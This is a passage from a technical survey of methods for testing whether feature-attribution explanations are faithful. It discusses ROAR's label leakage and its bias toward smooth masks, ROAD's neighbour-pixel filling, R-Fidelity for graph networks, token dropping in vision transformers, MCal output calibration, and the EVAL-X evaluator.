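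The bar means "given", so $I(M;Y \mid x')$ is what the mask adds for someone who already has the picture. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{I(x';Y)}_{\text{what ROAR measures}} = \underbrace{I(x';Y \mid M)}_{\text{remaining pixels}} + \underbrace{I(M;Y)}_{\text{shape of the mask}} - \underbrace{I(M;Y \mid x')}_{\text{correction}}.$$

Only the contribution of the remaining pixels should affect the result. The correction could cancel the leak, but it is zero if the removed pixels all have the same colour, because the mask is then visible in the picture and adds no information to it. With two equally common classes, the left-or-right example gives 0 bits from the remaining pixels, 1 bit from the mask and a correction of 0. The total of 1 bit is enough to identify the class every time.

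ROAR reports accuracy rather than bits of information, but the two are closely linked. With two equally common classes and $I$ bits of information about the class, the best possible accuracy is at least $(1+I)/2$ and also has an upper limit. With half a bit, for example, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and about 89%.

Rong and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18 classified about 85% of the full images correctly. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which contain only zeros and ones and no pixel values. It reached almost 80% with masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. Such masks may show the outlines of objects, so the explainer needn't be encoding the class in some contrived way. Either way, the new model can classify most images without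 the pixels that ROAR leaves in place. A small network could also detect, with almost no errors, which pixels had been replaced with a fixed colour. This confirms that the correction term is close to zero.

Under ROAR, this explainer's accuracy stayed at about 75% whether 10% or 50% of the pixels were missing. It ranked last of four Integrated Gradients variants when Rong and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), and first when they removed the least relevant pixels first (LeRF). Leakage would produce this pattern, because extra accuracy counts against an explainer in MoRF and in its favour in LeRF. Across all eight explainers in the study, the MoRF and LeRF rankings had a correlation of −0.01. The correlation rose to 0.61 when they replaced the removed pixels with blends of neighbouring ones. Their own test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in pixels this way and also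 skips the retraining.

Hooker and colleagues also trained models on the top-ranked pixels alone, and their Birdsnap results show a similar sign. A model trained on the tenth of each photograph that SmoothGrad applied to gradients ranks highest reached 64.64% accuracy, and one trained on the lowest-ranked tenth reached 65.02%. A random tenth gave about 38%, and the full photographs gave 66.65%. It is hard to believe that the best and worst tenths of a bird photograph are equally useful, and each almost as useful as the whole, but leakage through the masks would explain these results.

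Text can leak in the same way. Madsen and colleagues imagine a film-review dataset in which "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews. An explainer marks "and" as important only in positive reviews, so the test removes it only from those. Every review that still contains "and" is then negative, so a word that was only mildly useful now predicts the label perfectly. This happens because researchers usually ask the explainer to explain the correct label, so the label influences which words are masked. In one of Madsen and colleagues' experiments, on artificial stories with questions, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly as more words were masked, which should be impossible if masking only removes information.

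### Smooth masks get better scores

After retraining, accuracy depends on how much information about the label is lost by removing features. Removing the top-ranked features can destroy much of this information even when the ranking doesn't describe the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026; first posted in 2023) proves this with a two-feature example.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be $Y = X_1$, so the second feature is useless for predicting the label. A third coin flip, $Z$, determines which feature the model relies on. The explainer is perfectly faithful, so its map is $(2,1)$ when the model relies on the first feature and $(1,2)$ when it relies on the second. ROAR removes the higher-scoring feature and trains a new model.

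- If $Z=1$, the new model has only $X_2$ and can do no better than guessing, with 50% accuracy.
- If $Z=2$, the new model still has $X_1$ and reaches 100%.

The average is 75%. Suppose we now replace every map $(A_1, A_2)$ with $(A_1+A_2,\; A_1+A_2-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The two original scores always add up to 3, so the new map is always $(3,\, 3-\varepsilon)$ and contains no information about which feature the model uses. But ROAR now removes $X_1$ every time, and accuracy is always 50%. Because ROAR counts lower accuracy as better, this map scores better than a perfectly faithful one, even though it is identical for every model.

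The replacement rule uses only the map, and by the data processing inequality, no operation that uses only the map can add information about the model. Song and colleagues therefore applied two simple operations of this kind to ordinary attribution maps. One was a Gaussian blur, which averages each score with its neighbours, and the other was max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest in a 3-by-3 square around it. They compared the results with the untouched maps on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200). Three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels gave 81 comparisons for each operation.

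| Test | Better score after blurring | Better score after max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts record only the direction of each difference, and some of the differences are small. GradCAM gave no clear pattern, probably because its maps are coarse. ROAD makes the holes hard to see, but it shares the bias because it also takes its masks, and so the positions of the holes, from attribution maps.

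Some of these improvements may be genuine despite the inequality. Blurring can't add information to a map, but it can make the information already there easier to use. If a map is noisy, averaging neighbouring scores cancels some of the noise, so the top-ranked pixels may match the model's behaviour better.

That reply can't be made about rankings that contain no information about the model. Song and colleagues compared two such rankings on CUB-200, one that removes random pixels and one that removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining, in percent.

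| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random block | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

At 90% removal, accuracy is 5.3% with the random block and 62.0% with the random pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually look alike, so a model can infer scattered missing pixels from their surroundings, but not the middle of a large block. This is the same redundancy problem, but here it depends on the layout of the mask.

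Smoothness also predicts how real explainers score. Song and colleagues measured it by *total variation*, the amount by which neighbouring positions in a mask differ. Within each dataset and removal level, a linear fit on total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between rankings. This correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, because explainers with smooth maps might also be more faithful. Together with the random-block results, though, it makes ROAR scores hard to interpret unless the maps are about equally smooth.

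### Fine-tuning on the explainer's own removals

ROAR can also start from the original model's weights instead of random ones. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, do this for graph networks. In graph data, an input consists of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. For each explainer, they remove the top-ranked 10% of edges from the training graphs, fine-tune the original network on what remains, and test it on graphs with the same kind of removals. They repeat this at each level up to 90%. The *GInX score* at level $t$ is the error rate,

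$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t),$$

so higher is better. A second score, *EdgeRank*, adds up the rise in error from each level to the next, with more weight on early removals:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big).$$

An explainer does well on EdgeRank if it puts the most informative edges at the very top.

Fine-tuning worked as intended when Amara and colleagues tested it on artificial graphs whose class depends on whether they contain a grid or a house-shaped pattern. Removing the pattern's edges last should not reduce accuracy at first, but it did for the original network. The fine-tuned network's accuracy did not drop. When the pattern's edges were removed first, accuracy fell sharply after 10% of edges were gone.

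On real graphs, the results are less clear. Removing random edges did more damage than removing the edges chosen by five explainers, including GradCAM and Integrated Gradients, and Amara and colleagues conclude that those explainers are no better than chance. But on all but one of the datasets with known correct explanations, removing random edges also did about as much damage as removing the correct ones, which they attribute to correlations between edges. If a random ranking scores about as well as the correct one, scoring below random is weak evidence against an explainer.

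The results also depended heavily on how edges were removed. Deleting them outright raised the error rate by around 0.1, while keeping them in the graph with a weight of zero raised it by around 0.01. Amara and colleagues infer that the network can still learn from edges with zero weight, much as an image model can learn from the position of grey pixels. They use outright deletion for their main results.

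F-Fidelity also fine-tunes the original model, but it uses random masks, while GInX-Eval removes the edges that the explainer under test marks. The GInX-Eval study tests 12 explainers at nine removal levels, so it needs 108 fine-tuned networks for each dataset and network design, and no two explainers share a reference model. Each network can learn to classify without the edges its explainer marks. It can also learn which missing edges go with which class.

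Random masks are independent of the class, so training on them does not encourage a model to predict the class from the shape of the masked region. One fine-tuned copy can then score every explainer. However, an explainer's masks may look different from random ones, which would leave its masked inputs somewhat outside the copy's training distribution.

### The case for ROAR as a relative benchmark

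Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection that the retrained model is not the one whose predictions need explaining. They answered it by comparing each explainer with random removal. If removing an explainer's top pixels lowers the new model's accuracy much more than removing random ones, they argued, the original model very probably used those pixels too, since it learned the same task from the same images. On this view, the evidence is the difference between the two drops in accuracy, and the absolute accuracy matters little.

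The argument is reasonable, but it depends on what "random" means. Random blocks and random pixels are both chosen without using the model, yet at 90% removal their accuracies differ by 57 points. An explainer could therefore beat random pixels by a wide margin merely by marking compact regions. This matters for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two winners in the original study, because Hooker and colleagues observed that both seem to remove whole objects. VarGrad's 9.23% accuracy on Birdsnap is far below the 38.12% for random pixels, but above the 5.33% that a random block left on CUB-200. The Birdsnap and CUB-200 figures aren't directly comparable, because the datasets differ and Song and colleagues started their CUB-200 models from ImageNet weights. A fair baseline would be a random mask as smooth as the explainer's own.

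Madsen and colleagues respond to the leakage objection by arguing that a leak can make an explainer look less faithful than it is, but never more. That is true of a single explainer's score when the test removes the top-ranked features, because a leak can only raise the new model's accuracy. But it doesn't make a ranking of several explainers reliable. If two explainers are equally faithful and one leaks more, the other ranks higher for a reason unrelated to the model. The argument also fails when the test keeps the top-ranked features and removes the rest. Rong and colleagues describe a useless map that removes pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other, and it gets a perfect score in that version of the test.

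ROAR's critics don't suggest abandoning it. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' total variation alongside the scores, so that readers can see whether the top-scoring map was also the smoothest. Amara and colleagues propose using their own version of ROAR occasionally to check other metrics and supposedly correct explanations, not as a routine score.

Researchers still use ROAR to compare new explainers. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) change the path of Integrated Gradients so that an image's broad structure appears before its fine detail, which makes the maps less noisy. On CIFAR-10, their explainer had the best ROAR curve of those tested, with accuracy falling to about 30% at 50% removal. They also report the best ROAD scores on ImageNet and good overlap with object outlines.

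This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because ROAR and ROAD both favour smooth masks, and overlap with objects measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Kim and colleagues also report insertion and deletion scores, which require no retraining but expose the original model to unfamiliar inputs. Blurring the rival maps and rerunning ROAR would show how much of the new explainer's lead comes from smoothness.

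## Can the original model stay the reference if the masking is repaired?

Retraining produces a model that is used to masked inputs, but it is a different model from the one that made the predictions. Repairing the masking instead would be better, because the scores would still describe the original model. Researchers have tried filling the masked regions with plausible content, masking smaller regions and, for transformers, removing the masked patches from the input. MCal, a method from 2026, leaves the masked inputs unchanged and corrects the model's outputs.

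### Filling holes from neighbouring pixels

In ROAD, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. For a removed pixel $p$ with value $x_p$,

$$x_p = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D(p)} x_q + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in C(p)} x_q.$$

Here $D(p)$ is the set of four pixels that share a side with $p$, and $C(p)$ is the set of four that touch it only at a corner. Each direct neighbour has twice the weight of a diagonal one, and the weights add up to 1. Some neighbours may also have been removed, so Rong and colleagues write one equation for each removed pixel and solve them all together. They add a little random noise to the results, since a model could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages of their surroundings. They call the procedure *noisy linear imputation*.

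Suppose two removed pixels, $a$ and $b$, lie side by side across an edge. Every pixel on the left has brightness 0.2 and every pixel on the right has 0.8. The equations are

$$a = \tfrac{1}{6}(0.6 + b) + \tfrac{1}{12}(2.0), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{6}(2.4 + a) + \tfrac{1}{12}(2.0),$$

and the solution is about 0.37 for $a$ and 0.63 for $b$. The edge is softer than before but still there. If a whole region is missing, the same equations produce a smooth blur.

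The fill is meant to hide the mask as well as make the picture look more normal. In the formula for information leakage, the shape of the mask contributes $I(M;Y)$ and the correction takes away $I(M;Y \mid x')$. The difference between them can also be written as

$$I(M;Y) - I(M;Y \mid x') = I(x';M) - I(x';M \mid Y).$$

If nobody can tell from the filled picture $x'$ which pixels are new, both terms on the right are close to zero and the leak cancels out. Rong and colleagues' small detector network almost always recognised pixels of a fixed colour. It made far more mistakes with the linear fill, though that fill was still detectable.

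They ranked eight explainers on CIFAR-10 with each kind of fill and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both on the original model | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Original and retrained model, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Original and retrained model, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the linear fill, the original model ranks the explainers almost the same way a retrained model does, so Rong and colleagues skip the retraining. They report that this cuts the time to test one explainer by 99%, from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33 seconds.

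Despite the agreement in rankings, the original and retrained models differ greatly in accuracy when many pixels are removed. After removal of the top 10% of pixels, as ranked by the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the original model classified 67.7% of the filled images correctly and a retrained model 69.7%. At 50% removal, the figures were 45.6% and 67.5%. Some of that gap may come from the retrained model learning to use other features, but heavily filled images are probably still unfamiliar to the original model.

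The results on Food-101 are also less encouraging. Agreement between MoRF and LeRF on the original model fell from 0.32 with a fixed colour to −0.03 with the linear fill. Rong and colleagues argue that the explainers' curves lie close together on this dataset, so small differences can reorder them. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one explainer might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. That is reasonable, but it weakens the CIFAR-10 result, because agreement between the two orders was a large part of the case for the fill. Agreement between the original and retrained models was still high on Food-101, at 0.81 in both orders.

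Song and colleagues found that ROAD also favours smooth maps, so hiding the holes doesn't remove every effect of their layout. ROAD is still in use, for example in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which applies it to vision transformers in both removal orders, alongside an ordinary deletion test that fills the holes with the average colour.

### Filling holes with a generative model

An image generator can fill a masked region with realistic content, which is called *inpainting*. According to *Activation-Deactivation* (2025), researchers who wanted realistic fills used older generators, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), before moving to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests faithfulness with fills from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. *Photorealistic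 Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that such fills keep the altered images close to the training data, and lists medical uses such as replacing lesions with healthy tissue.

A good generator may put back the evidence that the test removed. For the classifier that outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow, a faithful map marks the snow, and the test cuts it out. The generator is given the trees, the animal and a little white at the edge of the hole, so it paints snow. The classifier still outputs "wolf", and the faithful map gets a bad score. A test that keeps only the marked region can instead give a map too good a score. The generator may paint a whole winter landscape from one strip of snow, and the strip then looks sufficient even though most of the evidence came from the generator.

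The generator draws the removed part $x_R$ from its estimate of $p(x_R \mid x_K)$, where $x_K$ is the part that remains. The test can therefore detect only what the removed pixels add beyond what the generator can guess from the rest. This is legitimate to measure, but it doesn't show which pixels the classifier used. ROAR has the same problem with "dull" and "clumsy", but here it occurs without any retraining.

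Rong and colleagues also tried a GAN. Of their three fills, it gave the most natural pictures and was the hardest to detect, but it painted new patterns on a dog's coat. With half the pixels removed on CIFAR-10, again using the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the original model's accuracy was 66.6% with the GAN, 45.6% with the linear fill and 14.7% with a fixed colour. A model retrained on the GAN's pictures reached 70.7%, so these pictures were not very unfamiliar to the original model. Yet the agreement between MoRF and LeRF on the original model was −0.07, far below the 0.58 for the linear fill. Realistic pictures evidently aren't enough to make the test consistent. One possible cause is that the GAN restores evidence the masking removed, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

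How much of the removed content inpainting restores may depend on small settings. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) builds a version of LIME that inpaints the switched-off regions, and compares masks enlarged by 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels. The enlargement is probably meant to cover a thin rim of the object that would otherwise remain around the hole and lead the generator to paint the object back in. Enlarging by 3 pixels scored best on most of the reported statistics. Those scores measure how confidently the classifier recognises a crop around the highlighted region, so they don't show which setting makes the fairest removal test.

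Generative filling is unsuitable for some models. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies classifiers that detect traces left by image generators. Filling a region with a diffusion model adds such traces, so it introduces the kind of evidence that masking is meant to remove. The paper recommends copying in the pixels of a paired source image instead, which requires having such an image.

### Removing only part of the explanation

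A smaller hole is usually less disturbing than a large one. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, use this in a method now known as *R-Fidelity*. They remove a random share of the explanation's edges, record the model's output, and repeat with new random choices. Let $G$ be the input graph, $\Psi$ the explanation, $f_y$ the model's probability for the label $y$, and $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ a random sample containing a share $\alpha$ of the edges it is given. The two scores are

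$$RFid^{+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G) - f_y(G - E_{\alpha_1}(\Psi))\big],$$

$$RFid^{-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G) - f_y(\Psi + E_{\alpha_2}(G - \Psi))\big].$$

In the first, $\alpha_1$ is the share of the explanation that is removed. In the second, $\alpha_2$ is the share of the edges outside the explanation that is *kept*. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the probability versions of Fid+ and Fid-. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph intact, so every explanation scores zero. The notation differs in *F-Fidelity*, where Zheng and colleagues restate the method with both alphas as the share removed.

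In a graph of 200 edges with a 40-edge explanation, ordinary Fid+ deletes all 40 explanation edges. With an alpha of 0.5, where the two notations coincide, R-Fidelity deletes a random 20 of them and leaves 180 edges in the graph. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the 20, so the experimenter averages over a sample of draws, 50 in the original study. Ordinary Fid- keeps only the 40 explanation edges, while R-Fidelity's version also keeps a random 80 of the other 160.

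Now suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 1 when a certain ring of five edges is complete, and 0 when it is broken. $RFid^+$ is then the share of draws that break the ring. If the explanation contains the whole ring, the chance that all five edges survive is

$$\frac{20 \cdot 19 \cdot 18 \cdot 17 \cdot 16}{40 \cdot 39 \cdot 38 \cdot 37 \cdot 36} \approx 0.02,$$

so the score is about 0.98. If the explanation contains only two of the ring's edges and 38 irrelevant ones, both survive in 24% of draws, and the score is 0.76.

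| Share of explanation removed | Contains all five ring edges | Contains two | Contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (4 edges) | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 50% (20 edges) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 100% (40 edges) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So deleting a random sample of the explanation keeps the graph familiar to the model and can also distinguish the complete explanation from the partial one. Deleting the whole explanation can't distinguish them because it breaks the ring in both cases.

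Zheng and colleagues tested the method on three artificial datasets and on MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. In each dataset, a known pattern of edges determines the label. They damaged the correct explanations by dropping some of their edges and adding irrelevant ones, then checked whether the scores fell as the damage grew. The ideal correlation between score and damage is −1. The tests removed a tenth of the explanation. GCN and GIN are two designs of graph network.

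| Network and data | Ordinary Fid+ | R-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Seven of the eight results are nearly perfect, and the eighth is exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalizes poorly on Tree-Grid, although it classified 97% of the test cases correctly. But the network may not rely on the grid pattern in the way the dataset's designers intended, in which case the "correct" explanation would be wrong for this model. The results can't be used to decide between these possibilities, because the experiment is based on the assumption that an accurate network uses the intended pattern.

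The method also depends on a low alpha. With GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation turned positive once the share removed exceeded about 0.2, so the alpha of 0.5 in the worked example would have been a bad choice there. But a low alpha makes the test weak when the evidence is redundant, because removing a tenth of the edges will often leave at least one copy of it intact. The repeated draws also increased the time needed to score the correct explanations for GCN on MUTAG from 57 seconds to 302.

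In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng and colleagues raise two objections to their own earlier method. First, some models react badly even to light masking, as the CIFAR-100 ResNet did when it lost 17 points with 5% of the pixels masked. Second, removing a fixed share of a large explanation can still remove much of the image. If an explanation covers 80% of an image, removing half of it masks 40% of the image. Capping the total amount removed deals with the second objection, but no choice of alpha helps a model that can't tolerate light masking.

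### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A vision transformer doesn't need a value at every pixel. It cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. Its attention layers then update each token by averaging over all of them:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \in K} \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \in K} e^{s_{il}}}\, v_j.$$

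Here $K$ is the set of tokens present, $v_j$ is the content of token $j$, and $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant it is to token $i$. A blacked-out patch is still in $K$, so its black content is included in the average. Jain and colleagues instead drop the token before the first attention layer. The weights on the remaining tokens then add up to 1, and those tokens keep their position information, so patches on either side of the gap aren't treated as neighbors.

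Token dropping reduced missingness bias and let the removal test separate good maps from random ones, but the most relevant evidence is a comparison with retraining. Jain and colleagues trained another small transformer with a random half of the patches dropped from each image. As they removed more patches at test time, the original and retrained transformers changed their predictions at nearly the same rate. A ResNet and its retrained counterpart behaved very differently. Because training with missing patches made so little difference to the transformer, Jain and colleagues conclude that the original can be tested directly. Of the four repairs, this one has the best claim to leave both the model and the meaning of its output intact. However, the comparison is of overall rates, and two models can change the same number of predictions without changing the same ones.

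Token dropping cannot be used on convolutional networks, which have no tokens. Tokens are also coarse. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch is due for removal, so removing a single pixel removes all 256 in its patch. Removing a 14-by-14 square that straddles four patches removes 1,024 pixels, over five times the square's area. Maps that rank individual pixels, such as gradients, lose most of their detail in such a test. A token also cannot be partly dropped, which rules out explainers that gradually adjust a mask with values between 0 and 1.

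Other architectures allow something similar. *READ* (2026) evaluates explanations of video models that process tokens in a sequential scan. It runs each test twice, once with removed regions replaced by the clip's average and once with only the kept tokens in the scan. Dropping tokens shortens the sequence, and a shorter sequence may itself be unusual input for a model that carries information forward step by step, so it is sensible to report both versions.

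### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Sridhar and colleagues leave the inputs alone and work on the other end of the model. Their method, MCal, takes the raw class scores $z$ that the model outputs for a masked input and applies a linear correction,

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

They leave the model's weights unchanged and fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked input predicts the class the model chose for the intact one. With $m$ classes, the correction has $m^2 + m$ parameters, which is only 20 for their four-class brain-scan task. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and every run in their timing experiment finished within five seconds.

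Suppose masking tends to add 1.5 to the score for "healthy". A masked scan with the tumour still in view gets 2.0 for "healthy" and 1.0 for "tumour", and one with the tumour covered gets 3.0 and 0.5. The model labels both scans "healthy", so a test that counts labels can't distinguish them. Subtracting 1.5 from each "healthy" score gives 0.5 against 1.0 for the first scan and 1.5 against 0.5 for the second. The first scan's label is now "tumour", as it should be, and the second's is still "healthy". But if the model had given both scans the same scores, no choice of $W$ and $b$ could have separated them.

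Sridhar and colleagues compared MCal with fine-tuning the whole model on inputs with half the features masked. They used eight medical benchmarks: three of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), two of exam questions, and three of tabular data such as fetal heart-rate measurements. They evaluated both methods with their missingness bias score, where lower is better.

Full fine-tuning left less bias than any other method on the brain scans. It left a bias of 0.027 on the chest X-rays and 0.022 on the breast tissue. On the tabular tasks it left between 0.0056 and 0.0066, while MCal left as little as 0.00002 on one of them. On the three benchmarks plotted, the fine-tuned model was at least as accurate as the uncorrected model at every masking rate.

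The comparison is somewhat uneven. MCal's figures come from a separate correction fitted to each masking rate, while a single fine-tuned model had to handle every rate. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all rates usually does worse than fine-tuning. In longer training runs on the tabular data, fine-tuning sometimes beat MCal. The bias score compares only class totals. The results still support the claim that much of the bias is a simple skew in the outputs, at least on tasks with few classes. With 1,000 classes, the correction would need about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it could overfit.

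### Does the corrected system still count as the original model?

There is a good argument that the original model does stay the reference under MCal, because MCal only corrects that model's outputs. If the original ignores the word "clumsy", its outputs carry no information about that word, so the correction can't start using it, whereas a retrained model could. MCal therefore avoids the most serious objection to ROAR, which is that the retrained model may classify by different features.

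MCal does change the probabilities, and Sridhar and colleagues themselves write that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier. It is trained to predict the class chosen for the intact input, even when the mask hides everything that supported that class. Training therefore rewards predictions that stay the same after removal, whereas comprehensiveness depends on predictions changing. The effect appears in their results on brain scans, where the correction improved sufficiency for maps from LIME and a related explainer, SHAP, but lowered a score they call "sensitivity". They count the drop as greater robustness, but sensitivity is comprehensiveness under another name, and in a faithfulness test a lower value counts against the explanation. The maps also came from the corrected model, so the experiment doesn't show how explanations of the uncorrected model would score with the correction.

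An experimenter could apply the correction only to masked inputs, so that the prediction being explained is still exactly the original model's. The masked inputs would still go to a different reference model, in effect a copy of the original with only its last step fine-tuned. The experimenter could reasonably use this copy to identify which features reach the output, but would have less reason to treat its drop in probability as the original's.

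Keeping the model's weights unchanged doesn't guarantee that a masked input tests the right computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion scores depend only on the output, not on whether the altered image produced it through the same internal pathway as the intact one. For example, a filled photograph could keep the label "wolf" because the network has switched from using the snow to using the animal's ears, and no score based on the label would detect the change.

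## How does a model fine-tuned once on random masks work as the reference?

Training on random masks can also teach a reference model to handle missing features. This idea predates F-Fidelity, and Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used it in *Have We Learned to Explain?* to build EVAL-X, an evaluator meant to detect explainers that encode the prediction in their choice of features.

### Explainers that hide the answer in their choice of features

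These explainers are themselves neural networks. A *selector* network takes an input and outputs a mask of the features to keep, and a *predictor* network predicts the label from only those features. In L2X and INVASE, two explainers of this kind, both networks are trained together to predict the label correctly from few features. The reasoning is that if a few features are enough for the predictor, they must be the important ones.

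The two networks can earn this reward without finding any important features. The selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the label and pass it on through its choice of features. With MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, it could keep one corner pixel for every 0, the pixel beside it for every 1, and so on up to 9. All ten pixels are black background, but the predictor learns which digit each position stands for. Jethani and colleagues prove that such codes are optimal when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and every extra feature carries a penalty. Under these conditions, the best pair of networks never keeps more than one feature. L2X came close to this in practice, keeping a single pixel per image while its predictor still classified 96.0% of digits correctly, against 97.8% for a network that saw whole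 images.

A milder form of the problem occurs when a feature only determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, an image of the heart is informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass on, but leave the value itself out of the explanation. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether the troponin was abnormal.

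ROAR can't detect either trick because it trains its new model on the explainer's own masks, so the new model can learn the code just as the predictor could.

### EVAL-X trains on every kind of subset

Jethani and colleagues instead train the evaluator on masks that have nothing to do with any explainer. For each training input, they flip a fair coin for every feature to decide whether to keep it. If $m(x,r)$ is the input $x$ with only the features chosen by the coin flips $r$, and $q_\eta$ is the evaluator with weights $\eta$, the training maximizes

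$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_\eta(y \mid m(x,r))\big].$$

To test an explainer, researchers give the evaluator only the features that the explainer selected and measure the evaluator's accuracy. The training masks were random, so a given corner pixel was as likely to be left unmasked in an image of a 0 as in an image of a 7. The evaluator therefore didn't learn to link an unmasked corner pixel to either digit, and it can't use a label that the explainer encodes in its choice of pixels.

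The random masks also give the evaluator a well-defined target. Fair coin flips produce each of the $2^D$ possible subsets of $D$ features equally often, so the training objective is an average of $2^D$ ordinary objectives, one for each subset. Each objective is maximized when the evaluator's output equals the true probability of the label given the values of the features in its subset. Because the masked input shows which features are missing, a flexible enough evaluator can maximize all the objectives at once.

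On MNIST, the accuracy of an explainer's own predictor differed greatly from that of EVAL-X. The table below gives accuracy in percent. REAL-X, an explainer designed by Jethani and colleagues, trains its selector against a predictor that learns from random masks. BASE-X is a control that copies REAL-X's training procedure but trains the selector and predictor together.

| Explainer | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
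|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's single pixel is worth barely more than a guess among ten digits.

The optimality result applies to a perfect evaluator, but a real one has to spread its training over an enormous number of feature subsets. Jethani and colleagues measured the resulting error on artificial datasets with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, EVAL-X gave scores 0.001 to 0.027 lower than the separate models did. These differences were small, but they changed one ranking. On one of the three datasets, EVAL-X put L2X slightly ahead of INVASE (0.742 against 0.740), while the separate models put INVASE ahead (0.767 against 0.759).

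No such check is possible with 784 pixels, where the coin flips also produce too narrow a range of mask sizes. They keep 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so practically every training mask keeps between 320 and 465. A one-pixel input is far outside the evaluator's training data. The evaluator's result for L2X is surely right, because one background pixel can't identify a digit, but it would be unreliable for deciding which of two five-pixel explanations is better. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a similar ambiguity when a few features score higher than they should. The cause could be label leakage or the evaluator's own errors, and it is hard to tell which without knowing beforehand how the features relate to the label.

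### A code that random masks don't break

Random masks stop the evaluator from learning to infer the label from the positions of the shown features, but an explainer can also exploit those features' values. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call an explanation *encoding* if the explainer's choice of features provides information about the label beyond the features' values. Their example has three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c=1$, the label is a copy of $a$ with a 10% chance of error, and if $c=0$, it is a copy of $b$ with the same chance of error. An explainer that can select only one feature selects $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$, so the explanation omits $c$, the feature that determined the choice.

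An evaluator trained on random masks doesn't account for why $a$ was selected. It gives a probability of 0.7 that the label equals $a$, which is the average of 0.9 (when $c=1$) and 0.5 (when $c=0$). It therefore predicts $a$, and this prediction is right 90% of the time because the explainer shows $a$ only when the label depends on it. Even a model given all three features can't do better. An honest explainer that always selects $a$ gets only 70%.

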